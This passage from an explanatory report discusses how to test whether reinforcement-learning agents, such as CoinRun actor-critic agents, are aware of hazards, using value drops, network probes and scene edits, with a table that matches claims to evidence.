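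The critic's network therefore held much more information about how the game unfolds from one moment to the next, while the actor's network specialised in information about actions. Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects parts. The actor only has to detect whether the current part is faulty, while the critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines the remaining reward. A critic that kept only this number wouldn't have enough information to decide whether to accept the current part.

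The actor's network also gained information about future reward, although nobody trained it to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic, which during training led the agents to visit situations that revealed more about future reward.

They didn't test hazards, but their results are a good reason to probe the actor's network as well as the critic's. If only the critic's network predicts where an enemy will go, the agent can't use that prediction to choose its actions, so it would be misleading to say the agent was aware of where the enemy would go.

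A critic's values and an actor's choices can diverge in practice. Gao and colleagues' text agent succeeded more often when its critic helped choose the actions, so the critic's values contained information that the actor wasn't using. Conversely, one of the robot models described earlier completed 98.4% of its episodes even though its values hardly separated successes from failures.

The tester can find such disagreements at single hazards by adding a buzzsaw to a scene and recording how much the value and the probability of jumping change. The scene should come from near the end of the hazard window, when a competent player would jump, because there is no reason to jump earlier. If the value falls but the probability of jumping doesn't rise, only the critic has responded to the buzzsaw.

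### Testing the value in both directions

A low value can't reliably stand in for awareness, because it can appear when the agent is unaware of a hazard and be absent when the agent is aware of one. The value may be low for reasons unrelated to the hazard, or because only the critic responds to the hazard. It may also stay level when the agent has all the relevant information, because the agent is skilled or because the harm is sometimes the better option, as with lava in Crafter.

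People's judgements of danger also may not match how well they predict hazards. In the comparison of drivers from China, Spain and the UK, Ventsislavova reports that the Chinese drivers gave the clips the lowest danger ratings in both kinds of test, but anticipated the hazards as well as the others did on the prediction test. Using the ratings to measure awareness would have underestimated how aware these drivers were.

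Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, built a simulated driver that calculates valence and arousal separately. Valence compares how well things are going with what the driver expected a few steps earlier, so it behaves much like a change in value. Arousal depends on the predicted probability of a collision. In one run, an oncoming car stayed safely in its lane. Arousal peaked after about 1.4 seconds, as the cars approached each other, and valence peaked at about 4.2 seconds, once the danger was passing.

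However, the arousal formula measures uncertainty rather than simply estimating danger, so arousal is highest when a collision is as likely as not and would drop to zero if a collision were certain. The example shows that a designer can separate a prediction of harm from an evaluation, but not that a trained critic does so.

A tester can measure how well a fall in the value indicates awareness by comparing it with the results of the blackout test and the scene edits. Suppose that, according to those tests, an agent is aware of 800 out of 1,000 hazards. The value falls at 500 of those 800 and at 40 of the other 200. The agent was therefore aware of 93% of the 540 hazards where the value fell, but unaware of only 35% of the 460 where it didn't. For this agent, a fall would be good evidence of awareness, but the lack of a fall would be poor evidence that the agent was unaware.

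### The best case for using the value

CoinRun offers a good case for treating a low value as a sign of awareness. Agents there fail to reach the coin mainly because they die, so a sharp fall in an accurate critic's value amounts to a prediction of death.

Comparing values across a thousand edited scenes can reveal a great deal, even though each value is only one number. If the value is lower for a buzzsaw in the character's path than for one on a ledge, and lower again when the character is moving too fast to stop, the critic must be combining the blade's position with the character's speed, not just lowering the value whenever a blade is visible.

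The strongest evidence comes from editing the CoinRun network. The researchers found the buzzsaw signal by tracing what affected the value. When they removed that signal, the agent failed at buzzsaws far more often. The signal that helped explain the value was therefore also available to the actor.

This is a very good argument for starting with the value. But the evidence that the agent used the information came from the edit and the deaths that followed, not from the value. The signal also indicated that a buzzsaw was in view, which counts as perception and possibly comprehension, but it didn't predict where and when the character would hit it. The argument is weaker still for agents with separate networks, or with rewards that can fall for many reasons.

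### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each row of the table requires stronger evidence than the one above it.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The value falls before a collision in one recording | "The value fell 14 steps before the collision" |
| Low values forecast deaths on new levels | "The value predicts failure" |
| Deleting the buzzsaw removes the fall, and the fall comes early enough to act | "The agent recognises buzzsaws as hazards" |
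| As above, and a probe can read where and when the harm would come from activity that feeds the actor | "The agent's network contains information about where and when the harm would come" |
| As above, and altering that information changes the agent's actions to match | "The agent is aware of the hazard" |

If the actor and critic have separate networks, it is more accurate to say that the critic recognises buzzsaws as hazards than that the agent does. The claim should also name the kind of hazard and the conditions of the test, because an agent may be aware of buzzsaws in plain view but have no information about one hidden behind an enemy.

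If the value stays level at a buzzsaw, the tester can report that the value didn't respond, but needs stronger evidence to say that the agent was unaware of the buzzsaw. For example, the tester could show that the agent's picture and memory contained no information about the buzzsaw, or that adding and removing it made no difference to the agent's actions, even at moments when a competent player would have jumped.
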